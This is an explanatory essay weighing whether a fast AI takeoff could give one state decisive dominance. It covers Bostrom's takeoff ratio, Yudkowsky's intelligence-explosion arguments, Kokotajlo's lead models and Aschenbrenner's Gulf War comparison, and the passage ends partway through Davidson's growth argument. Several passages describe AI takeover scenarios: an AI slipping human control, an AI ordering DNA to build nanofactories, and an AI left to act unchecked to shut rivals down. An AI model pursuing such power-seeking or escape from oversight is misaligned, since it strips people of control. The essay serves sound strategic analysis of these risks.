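# Whether a fast AI takeoff could give one state a decisive advantage over all others

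## What the claim says and where it comes from

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the first state to build a sufficiently capable AI system would gain such a lead, perhaps within days or even hours. In their account, the system would improve itself until it was far ahead of anything rivals had, then uncover their secrets and breach their defences. Whether or not these writers are right, a government that believes them has reason to race to build such a system and to fear another state building it first.

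Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement is supposed to drive this transition, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. A 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive US news site, compares this to a factory that builds better factories.

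Such a loop can be weak or strong. Katja Grace gives an example in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of a reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose Google makes searching the internet 10% faster. Its staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching, or 0.5% of their working hours, so they save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, which nobody would notice. Now suppose Google's products also drove its staff around, arranged their meals and organised their thoughts, and all of these became 10% better at once. The staff might become close to 10% more productive, and each round of improvement would noticeably speed up the next. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which recursive self-improvement compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

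The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include cases in which humans still do almost all the work. By that definition, it is already happening. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI systems in his own laboratory increasingly help to develop the next generation, according to Common Dreams. His statement is consistent with either an intelligence explosion or Grace's figure of 1.0005.

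### The four steps

In its full form the claim is a chain:

1. An AI system improves itself very fast, passing from roughly human level to superintelligence in hours or days.
2. One state alone holds the system, and no rival copies it, builds an equal or disables it in time.
3. The system's ability gives that state near-total access to its rivals' secrets and defences.
4. The access becomes lasting dominance, because the rivals can neither strike back nor recover.

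A failure at any step breaks the chain. If two countries go through an intelligence explosion in the same month, the result is two superintelligences and no master. If one country has the only superintelligence but cannot find its rival's missile submarines, it still faces nuclear retaliation. Chains are also less probable than they feel. Someone who gave each step a 70% chance, on the assumption that the earlier steps had held, should give the whole about 24%. (The 70% is only an illustration.)

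If one step in the argument fails, defenders can replace it with a weaker one. For example, the argument might still work if it assumes a lead of months instead of days, or robot factories that produce weapons instead of access to enemy networks. But each change results in a different claim, and evidence for the weaker version does not carry over to the stronger one.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a similar chain, which it calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems take over most or all of AI research. Progress then depends only on how good the best systems are at that research, so any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen, and even a small lead at that point becomes insurmountable. The leader turns its AI to military technology, including cyberattacks that might disable a rival's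 means of retaliation, and eventually uses threats or force to stop every other AI programme. The argument depends heavily on the claim that the gap can only widen. That claim holds if nothing leaks to rivals and if no shortage of energy or compute (the hardware available to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas) slows the leader down. Proponents respond to the concern about shortages by arguing that AI would speed up the design and production of better chips, but this does not address leaks.

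The standard vocabulary for takeoff speed comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries; Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Speed matters because it limits how others can respond. States can negotiate treaties and build institutions over decades, and can still bargain, spy and threaten over months, but within days they can do little beyond what they had already prepared.

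Usage has since changed. In the essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale calls a transition lasting months to years a "slow takeoff", though it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. Two writers who disagree about whether takeoff will be slow may therefore expect it to take the same number of months.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's singleton

The idea of an intelligence explosion is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence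 far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make. He favoured building it, and wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depends on its early construction.

The passage contains only the first of the chain's four steps. Good did not say how long it would take. He also assumed that designing the next machine would not become so much harder that the gains ran out. Yudkowsky opened *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph but treated the growth rate as an open problem. Good described all of humanity falling behind the machines and did not mention one country getting ahead of another.

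The timescale of hours came later. According to Pimpale, the science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised Good's idea in the 1990s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued from 2001 onwards that recursive self-improvement could carry a system through takeoff in days or even hours. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for the kind of machine he had in mind, which LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes as an AGI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. Such a program could start on its next version as soon as it had finished the last. Today's leading systems are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of data over a long training process, and each new generation needs more data and training. Pimpale concludes that this approach, if it continues, suggests a takeoff of months or years. An AI researcher might still find a quicker method,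 but the original reason for expecting hours assumed a design that the field has not followed.

The political half of the claim comes from Bostrom (2005). *What is a Singleton?* gave the name singleton to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could all qualify. One route to a singleton is a breakthrough in AI that gives one party a decisive lead, which it then uses to keep others from catching up, above all in the technologies that matter for its security. A singleton might last forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

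Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. This gives very little support to the claim about a first state with AI, though people sometimes take it as support. His grounds included the long historical trend from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, and a singleton that grew slowly out of treaties would also satisfy his hypothesis.

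*Superintelligence* then introduced the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on how far the leader is ahead of its rivals at the time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, a superintelligence that faces other superintelligences may confer no advantage at all.

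A state may have a decisive advantage and not use it. The usual historical comparison is the American nuclear lead in the early Cold War. According to Pimpale, senior military figures urged a preventive war before the Soviet Union could catch up, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected number of deaths. Pimpale would therefore call an advantage decisive only if its holder might plausibly have the political will to use it, whereas Bostrom treated ability and willingness separately. The Americans may not even have had the ability. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader argued that a few atomic bombs in 1945 could have won control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, its army and most of its factories, and would hardly have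 collapsed after losing a few cities. A state that alone owns the most powerful weapon on Earth may still fall short of dominance, and the United States lost its monopoly within a few years.

### A state, a machine or a company

Three different parties might come out on top, and arguments about one of them often slide into arguments about another.

The claim assumes that a state can control the AI system it uses. Amadori and colleagues say this assumption separates the dominance doctrine from what they call the extinction doctrine, whose adherents expect much the same pace of progress but think that humanity will lose control of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present international anarchy with a hierarchy, but that an AI system beyond human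 control might itself end up at the top. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the constraints that keep human powers from exploiting a decisive advantage, such as a reluctance to stake everything on an even bet, need not restrain an artificial system. So even if superintelligence could overpower the world, it does not follow that Washington or Beijing could use it to do so.

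A company's market lead is also different from a state's decisive advantage. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That forecast is about competition between firms, which have no armies and operate under governments that do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, thought an economically dominant firm much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. A company's lead could become a state's lead if the government took over the company's systems, but that step needs a separate argument.

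### From theory to state policy

For about a decade the idea circulated mainly among people who worked on AI risk. One of the main ways it reached politics was through *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. In one essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence could very quickly produce decades of progress in military research. He expected governments to recognize this and the United States and China to race each other. Pimpale notes that many people in the technology industry and in government read the series, and that Ivanka Trump publicly recommended it.

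Later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as Rendall and colleagues record. The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The Trump administration also adopted the idea of a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists more than 90 measures, and its coordinator David Sacks justified the plan by saying that the United States must win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. In November 2025 an executive order on the Genesis Mission programme described a race for global technological dominance and compared the task in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. On September 13, 2026, a day after Amodei had called on the AI industry to slow down, a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked President Trump whether it should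 do so or accept stricter rules. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there: "Whoever wins AI wins." This account comes from a Common Dreams article that attacks the policy.

These statements share the argument's conclusion but leave out its steps. Neither Sacks's justification nor Trump's remark mentions self-improvement, a takeoff within days or access to Chinese defences. Someone could make both statements while regarding AI as an important but ordinary technology, like steel or semiconductors, where being first is an advantage. The Commission came closer to the argument by naming AGI as the thing to acquire. None of this is evidence that the US government has examined the four-step claim and found it sound.

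The signs of such a belief are weaker in China. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues note that the chief executive of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has named AGI as the company's primary objective, but this is a company's goal, not a state programme. Aschenbrenner wrote of Chinese mobilisation as still to come, though he expected China to be a formidable competitor once it mobilised. Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility of a decisive lead can set off an arms race, because neither side can safely assume that the other has dismissed it. The belief can therefore do harm even if the first step towards such a lead would never have happened.

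### Four positions

Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of the view that self-improvement could put one AI project beyond all others within hours or days, before anyone else could respond. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of only months could be decisive, because AI might go from roughly human level to far above it in that time. The economist Robin Hanson, and later Christiano, argued that AI will improve gradually and across many projects, although Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The political scientist James Fearon, as summarised by Rendall and colleagues, argues that a nuclear-armed rival could protect its ability to retaliate with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

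## The case for a decisive lead within hours or days

The fast view depends on the first two steps of the chain: a takeoff within hours or days, and a single project going through it. Bostrom argued for both with a simple equation and a point about timing. Yudkowsky's arguments concern brains, software and computers.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom starts from a definition, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

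Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves the rate unchanged if recalcitrance also doubles.

While humans do the research, optimisation power grows only as fast as laboratories can hire people and buy machines. Bostrom expects it to rise when AI reaches human level, because success will attract money and attention. The bigger change comes at what he calls the crossover, when the system's own work begins to drive most of its further improvement. From then on, each gain in the system's intelligence also increases optimisation power.

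Suppose, for illustration, that human researchers supply 100 units of effort and the AI supplies 1. Doubling the AI's capability then raises total effort from 101 to 102, or about 1%. Once the AI supplies 100 units, the same doubling raises the total from 200 to 300, or 50%. Once it supplies 10,000, the total nearly doubles, from 10,100 to 20,100. The feedback exists from the start, but it's barely noticeable until the AI does a large share of the work, so slow progress before that point is weak evidence about the pace afterward.

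A takeoff in hours requires more than the crossover. If effort grows in proportion to ability and recalcitrance stays constant, the system's ability doubles at regular intervals, which could be a day or a decade long. The doublings speed up only if recalcitrance falls. (Later growth models address the same issue with r, the returns to research effort, which is above 1 when progress accelerates.) For the whole takeoff to last only hours, recalcitrance must also start very low.

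Bostrom gave several reasons why a takeoff might be fast. Researchers might have everything in place except one key insight, so that a single discovery brings a large jump. A system might contain two ways of solving problems, one hard to improve and one easy, and its progress would suddenly speed up when the easy one overtook the other. People might also fail to notice progress among systems below human level because all of them look stupid. Untapped resources could also speed up progress, since a machine that had just learned to read well could absorb the whole internet, and its owners could buy many times more hardware.

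Grace found this part of the case weak. She argued that a last missing insight rarely transforms a large project, and that the same argument could be made about any technology. She also doubted that a project would reach human level without having already used cheap and useful resources. Later events support her on reading material, since developers now train language models on much of the public internet long before the models can do research alone. One reader replied that the ability to use a resource might arrive suddenly, since a system that cannot read gains nothing from a library, but admitted that this sudden arrival would itself need explaining. Another suggestion was that a human-level system could earn or steal extra resources. That would help nine people in a basement far more than a government project that already had all the money it could use.

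In Grace's ten-step reconstruction of the argument, human-level AI becomes superintelligence "within minutes to years". Someone could accept all ten steps and still expect this to take three years, so the claim that it would take only hours needs further support.

### Why Yudkowsky expects large and rapid gains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite built in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate an intelligence explosion. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, the reaction grows. In the Chicago pile the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down.

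The pile's chain reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the further decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same gain per round, 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

The generation time of self-improvement, the time one full round takes, matters in the same way. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory is like the slow pile, while one that rewrites its code or rents more computers can start the next round almost at once. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence about minds, and gives separate reasons for expecting large gains and short rounds.

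The first of them is reinvestment. Farming, writing, science and computers all gave people more resources for further discoveries, but nobody could use those resources to get a larger brain or faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve its own thinking, so the growth rates of human history may be a poor guide to its progress. Yudkowsky gives a deliberately crude example. If human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and the researchers then run on those computers, the next doublings take 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe the result, but he thinks it shows that progress should go faster when the researchers themselves improve.

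Yudkowsky also expects an AI to find large gains in hardware that already exists. An investment that returns a tenth of a percent an hour, compounded hourly, grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that returns 100-fold in a year. A system looking for fast growth would therefore improve its software and take over existing machines before it built anything. Chess offers some evidence that better software can produce large gains. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, ran at 11.8 billion operations per second and had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202, about 500 points higher, on an ordinary processor running at 2.4 billion, a fifth of the speed. Human programmers took roughly a decade to achieve this, so the example is little evidence of how quickly an AI could write better software. Yudkowsky also notes a less favourable fact,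 that a fixed program needs its computing power multiplied for each equal step up in rating.

The third argument compares humans with apes. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. Evolution produced those improvements through blind mutation and selection. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. Brains also grew as they became more efficient, instead of shrinking and doing the same work with less energy, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. Yudkowsky argues that if a blind process could make such steady progress, a system that understands its own design and gets better at improving it should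 go much faster.

But humans may have made a leap that can't be repeated. Much of their advantage over chimpanzees comes from language, writing and large populations, and a single person without any of these would not reach the Moon. Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed some threshold, but he doubts that so young a species is already 99% of the way across it. He imagines thousands of copies of Einstein who could pass skills to each other perfectly. This is a reasonable guess, but the fossil record can't confirm it, because it covers only the path from ape to human. That path took millions of years, so the record also gives no evidence that a similar leap could happen within hours.

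Yudkowsky thinks the process could begin before a machine is smarter than everyone, which Good supposed was necessary. He roughly estimates that the starting point is well above a program that merely optimises other programs and well below a fast machine version of the mathematician John von Neumann. A system below that point would stall if left to itself, while one above it would improve at a runaway pace. He expected the range in between, where self-improvement is slow and steady, to be narrow. Today's systems are not a direct test of this, because they help human researchers rather than improve themselves unaided.

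He is also much less definite about timing than people often assume. He writes that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last seconds, days, months or years. His firmest claim is that the gains would be large.

In Yudkowsky's account, the AI then turns intelligence into physical power. It works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes molecules to order, and uses the products to build microscopic factories. He thought that if pure thought could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins, and six years later there is no molecular nanotechnology. A defender can fairly answer that AlphaFold is a specialised program and that a superintelligence would solve the rest. Still, progress on protein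 structure prediction left most of the work of developing nanotechnology undone.

### Six months as 500,000 years

In his June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris said that being six months ahead meant being "500,000 years ahead, at a minimum", as the Future of Life Institute reports.

If a machine thinks a million times as fast as a human, it can do about 20,000 years of human thinking in a week and half a million years in six months. A rival who starts six months later would face a machine that had already done more years of thinking than our species has existed.

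The speed isn't physically absurd. Yudkowsky uses the same factor in an illustration, and points out that neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second and that their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. A mind a million times faster than a person's could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and 2,400 years of thinking, roughly the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing, in about 21 hours. But as Yudkowsky allows, the first machine to match human ability might need so much hardware that it thought no faster than a person, or even more slowly. Harris's calculation holds only if the machine runs at full speed from the first day.

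The argument also equates thinking time with progress. That works fairly well for mathematics, but not for particle physics, where researchers wait years for an accelerator, or for much of astronomy, where they queue for telescopes. Even Yudkowsky's scenario includes a wait. Some of the laboratories he mentions deliver in 72 hours, which would be over 8,000 years to a mind running a million times faster than ours.

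The six-month lead would be worth far less than 500,000 years of ordinary progress if even a small share of a research programme's time went on experiments and construction. Suppose that share is 10% and the other 90% is thinking. If the thinking becomes instantaneous, the programme still takes a tenth as long as before, so it speeds up only tenfold and the lead is worth five years. If the share is 1%, the lead is worth 50 years. Either could matter a great deal in a war. AI research has delays too, because a new model needs training and testing, and faster thinking doesn't make the same computers finish sooner.

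Yudkowsky answers this objection by noting that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their researchers' thinking limits them more than their equipment does. He adds that a fast mind would invest heavily in faster instruments, which slower human researchers have had little need for, and could learn far more than we do from existing data. The point about laboratories is sound but supports only a modest speed-up. A laboratory that works eight hours a day can triple its use of instruments by running around the clock, but after that the instruments limit its work. Yudkowsky concedes that the time needed to build better ones could slow a takeoff, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in the Chicago pile. He doesn't expect raw speed to be the main driver, and notes that the dominant species on Earth doesn't have the fastest neurons.

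### Why only one project might take off

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, describes the original picture from Bostrom and Yudkowsky as one AI, built by one project, going through an intelligence explosion by itself. In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's reason for expecting this rests on comparing the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between the leading project and the next. If the takeoff is shorter than the gap, the leader completes its takeoff before any other project starts one.

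Bostrom looked at past technology races to gauge how far a leader might be ahead of its nearest rival. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit in October 1957, and the United States followed just under four months later. Yuri Gagarin flew in space 23 days before the first American. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. With any of these gaps, a takeoff lasting a week would end before the rival's began. A takeoff lasting a year would overlap with the rival's if the gap were as short as in either space race, but not if it were as long as in the race for the bomb.

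So the argument doesn't need the leader to start far ahead. Katja Grace gave a reason to expect a close race, pointing out that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which should therefore be improving about as fast. A close race can still have a single winner if the takeoff is short enough. Yudkowsky describes a project only seven days ahead of its nearest competitor whose AI turns that lead into a wide technological gap, then shuts the competitor down or restricts its growth. He also imagines an extreme case, which he doesn't find plausible, in which a trick produces superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, before any runner-up would be likely to find it.

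The seven-day scenario also requires that there be few leading projects, that they keep their research secret, and that their systems differ so much that one cannot easily use another's improvements. The leader's system must also be able to spread across more hardware without breaking up into parts with goals of their own. If many projects traded improvements instead, AI as a whole might advance very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. Yudkowsky leaned towards expecting a single winner, mainly because he thought the gains from self-improvement would outweigh everything else. He admitted that open-source chess programs, which improved faster because their makers shared code, had made it more credible to him that many projects would advance together.

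One system might be able to outdo the combined efforts of everybody else. Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 chess match in which Kasparov played over the internet against a team called the World. More than 50,000 people took part at some point, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and strong young players advised them. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov still won, after four months and 62 moves. Large numbers of people combine their intelligence inefficiently, and copies of an AI might do it much better. But Kasparov's opponents were mostly amateurs, whereas rival states would by then have AI systems of their own, possibly only a little weaker than the leader's.

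### Schmidt's version

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has more recently argued that a rival only months behind could never catch up. His argument depends on progress following a particular pattern, but it doesn't require a takeoff within hours.

If the abilities of both sides double every four months and one side starts six months ahead, the leader remains about 2.8 times as capable as its rival for as long as the doublings continue. The rival reaches every milestone six months after the leader, including any that matter for its defence.

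Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the last: four months, two months, one month, two weeks. After seven and a half months, the leader has completed four doublings and is 16 times as capable as when it began. The rival has been going for six weeks and has not completed its first doubling. The same six-month head start now produces a gap that grows faster and faster.

Schmidt's conclusion is correct for the second case if the rival cannot copy the leader's work. Even then, "never" is too strong if progress eventually reaches a limit, because the rival would reach it six months after the leader unless the leader had used that time to stop the rival.

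### The pressure to act at once

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale argues that a project willing to seize control has a strong incentive to take the first workable opportunity, especially if it cannot see how close its competitors are. A better opportunity might come later, but a competitor could catch up in the meantime. Yudkowsky adds that the discoverer of a powerful and quickly usable improvement would have little reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars, if a few more seconds of secrecy would let it take far more. Rivals could also conclude that they should act first. The Future of Life Institute reports that Harris warned that governments in an arms race might attack whoever was on the brink of superintelligence.

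The leader might not need overwhelming force. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, one reader recalled that Cortés and Pizarro each overcame an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that the conquests owed much to European diseases and to the large numbers of local rebels who joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo thought this made the comparison better, since an AI could also recruit allies and play one faction against another. But Cortés needed about two years, and a lead gained within hours would leave little time to recruit allies. The claim about hours therefore depends more on immediate access to rivals' computer systems, and the evidence for that comes from hacking.

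A fast takeoff also causes trouble for the leading state. Yudkowsky estimates that governments take weeks or months to react. If a takeoff happens too quickly for Beijing to respond, Washington can't direct it either, unless officials have made plans in advance or authorised the AI to act without them. If they rely on the AI to act alone, the state's victory depends on a system that nobody has had time to check.

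### The premises that evidence could settle

Bostrom's ratio is true by definition, and a takeoff shorter than the gap between projects must finish before the next project's takeoff starts. The rest of the fast view depends on empirical questions: how hard further improvement becomes around human level, how long each round takes, how much existing hardware could do with better software, how far apart the leading projects are, and how often progress has to wait for an experiment. Hanson and Christiano dispute the fast view's answers to several of these.

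*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the EA Forum, makes the harsher charge that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff are circular, because each is plausible only if one already assumes that the takeoff, or some important part of it, is fast. This seems fair to the argument about two ways of solving problems, which assumes that one of them improves quickly. It is less fair to Yudkowsky, whose evidence from evolution and chess doesn't presuppose his conclusion, though it falls well short of establishing a timescale. Yudkowsky asked for models precise enough that history could prove some of them wrong. AI developers can now supply some of the data for such models by measuring how long a round of improvement takes when AI does most of the research, and how much of that time is spent on training and testing.

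## The case that a lead of months or years would be enough

A slower takeoff gives rivals time to respond, but it also gives the leader time to turn better AI into better weapons, more factories and a larger economy. Several writers therefore think one state could dominate the others even if no AI system improved itself overnight.

### Thirty years of progress in a few months

Christiano expected the transition to advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster, which writers on AI often call a soft takeoff. In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted this forecast for the sake of argument and still saw a chance of 30% or more that a single AI project would gain the ability to take over the world.

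Kokotajlo's evidence comes from military history. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have had an edge over the entire world of 30 years earlier equal to at least 400 points in chess ratings. A chess player with a 400-point edge wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after navies had adopted iron-hulled steamships, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough if progress becomes 10 times as fast, and a lead of under four months if it becomes 100 times as fast.

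One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 relied on trade that the world of 1910 could not have provided. Kokotajlo, who admits he is no historian, answered that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, and then used the industry there. The reader replied that the German tanks would have run out of fuel first, because the industries of 1910 could not have supplied enough, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. The reader also cited the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, when most of the serious weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989. The Americans won the early battles easily but still failed to get the government they wanted.

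Kokotajlo uses a simple model to show that a project can have a lead of months or years without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, every project can use all published ideas, plus whatever it has discovered and kept to itself. Suppose there are 1,000 published ideas, the leader has 100 private ones and the runner-up has 60. The leader can then use 1,100 ideas and the runner-up 1,060, even though the rest of the world has discovered far more than the leader. If having more ideas helps a project find new ones, the leader's private stock will grow faster than the runner-up's.

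A leader could lose its technological lead through leaks, spying or sales. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly while research sped up enormously, because people would still run the projects. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. AI companies have already gone years without a profit, so a leader could rely on money from investors or a government instead of selling its best technology. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo answers that far more leaks out of a whole economy than out of one AI project.

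He sketched a scenario in which the leading companies stop publishing, one of them starts a year ahead, and its lead narrows to six months midway through the takeoff. He thought those six months would bring as much progress as 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But he had first forecast progress at 10 to 100 times the Industrial Revolution's pace, which would yield only 5 to 50 years' worth in six months. The scenario therefore depends on progress three times as fast as his original forecast.

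### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo later found a more serious error. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused two measures of a lead: how many private ideas the leader has that its rival lacks, and how long the rival would need to get as far as the leader is now.

Suppose the world produces 100 useful ideas a year, so a three-year lead amounts to 300 ideas that only the leader has. If everyone then works ten times as fast, a rival can find 300 ideas in under four months, so the three-year lead shrinks to that length even though the leader has lost none of its ideas.

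Kokotajlo had argued that a shorter lead would be enough in a faster world, but the leader would still need to be the same number of ideas ahead. He requires a lead of 30 years at the old pace, three years at ten times that pace, or 0.3 years at 100 times that pace, each of which equals 3,000 ideas. The leader begins with a three-year lead at the old pace, or 300 ideas, and must gain another 2,700. Kokotajlo therefore concluded that, for a project producing only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

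He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it's as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

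In the example above, a leader that finds 10% of its new ideas in-house would need 27,000 new ideas to add 2,700 private ones, even if its rivals shared all of theirs. That would take 270 years at the old pace. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. With a 30% share, the leader in the example would need 90 years of progress at the old pace, which would take nine years at ten times that pace but only 11 months at 100 times. His revised claim is therefore much more plausible at the fast end of Christiano's forecast.

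He still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if the leader could keep it, and that leads of that length are fairly common in technology today. Whether any AI developer now has such a lead would have to be measured. But he told a reader that the correction had turned his main argument into something close to its opposite, because a takeoff spread across many projects tends to shrink leads.

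The correction weakens the case for a large state less than the case for a company. A state can tax a whole economy to pay for secret research and restrict what its companies publish or sell. Christiano himself agreed that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted only that a smaller body, such as a company, could do so.

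### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner bases a similar argument on a single war, the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had plenty of time to dig in, and an attacker normally needs three to five times the numbers of a dug-in defender. Yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and tank sights.

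He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of normal progress. A one-year lead equals only ten, so the lower end of his range requires a considerably faster pace.

The war shows that a large army with old equipment can lose quickly to a better-equipped one of similar size. But the coalition's lead was in weapons that its factories had already built and its soldiers already knew how to use. The coalition had also spent months moving them to the Gulf and nearly six weeks bombing Iraq before the 100-hour ground war began. A state that reaches superintelligence first starts with a lead in designs. If it needs a year to build and deploy the weapons, a rival one year behind will have its own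 superintelligence by the time the weapons are ready.

Aschenbrenner expects robots to shorten that delay. He thinks the leader's economy could grow by tens of percent a year, with robot factories turning out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But if the leader's economy grew by 30% a year and a rival's by 3%, the ratio of their sizes would rise by only about a quarter in the first year, compared with about tenfold over a decade. For a lead of only months, he relies on other methods, above all hacking that could shut down a military with older technology.

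The coalition's aims were also limited. It drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power. When the United States overthrew him in 2003, it again won the conventional war within weeks, but then spent years fighting insurgents who had far simpler weapons. Completely dominating a country the size of China would be much harder, even if China, like Iraq, had no nuclear weapons.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

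Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked in 2025 whether a leading state could become dominant without fighting, by outgrowing all other states. He considered only economics and set aside military intervention.

In recent history economies have grown at a roughly steady percentage each year. If two countries both grow by 3% a year and one is 50% larger, it stays 50% larger. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do every kind of work. A country could then spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would keep rising. (Most economists, as he acknowledges, don't expect AI to accelerate growth very much.)

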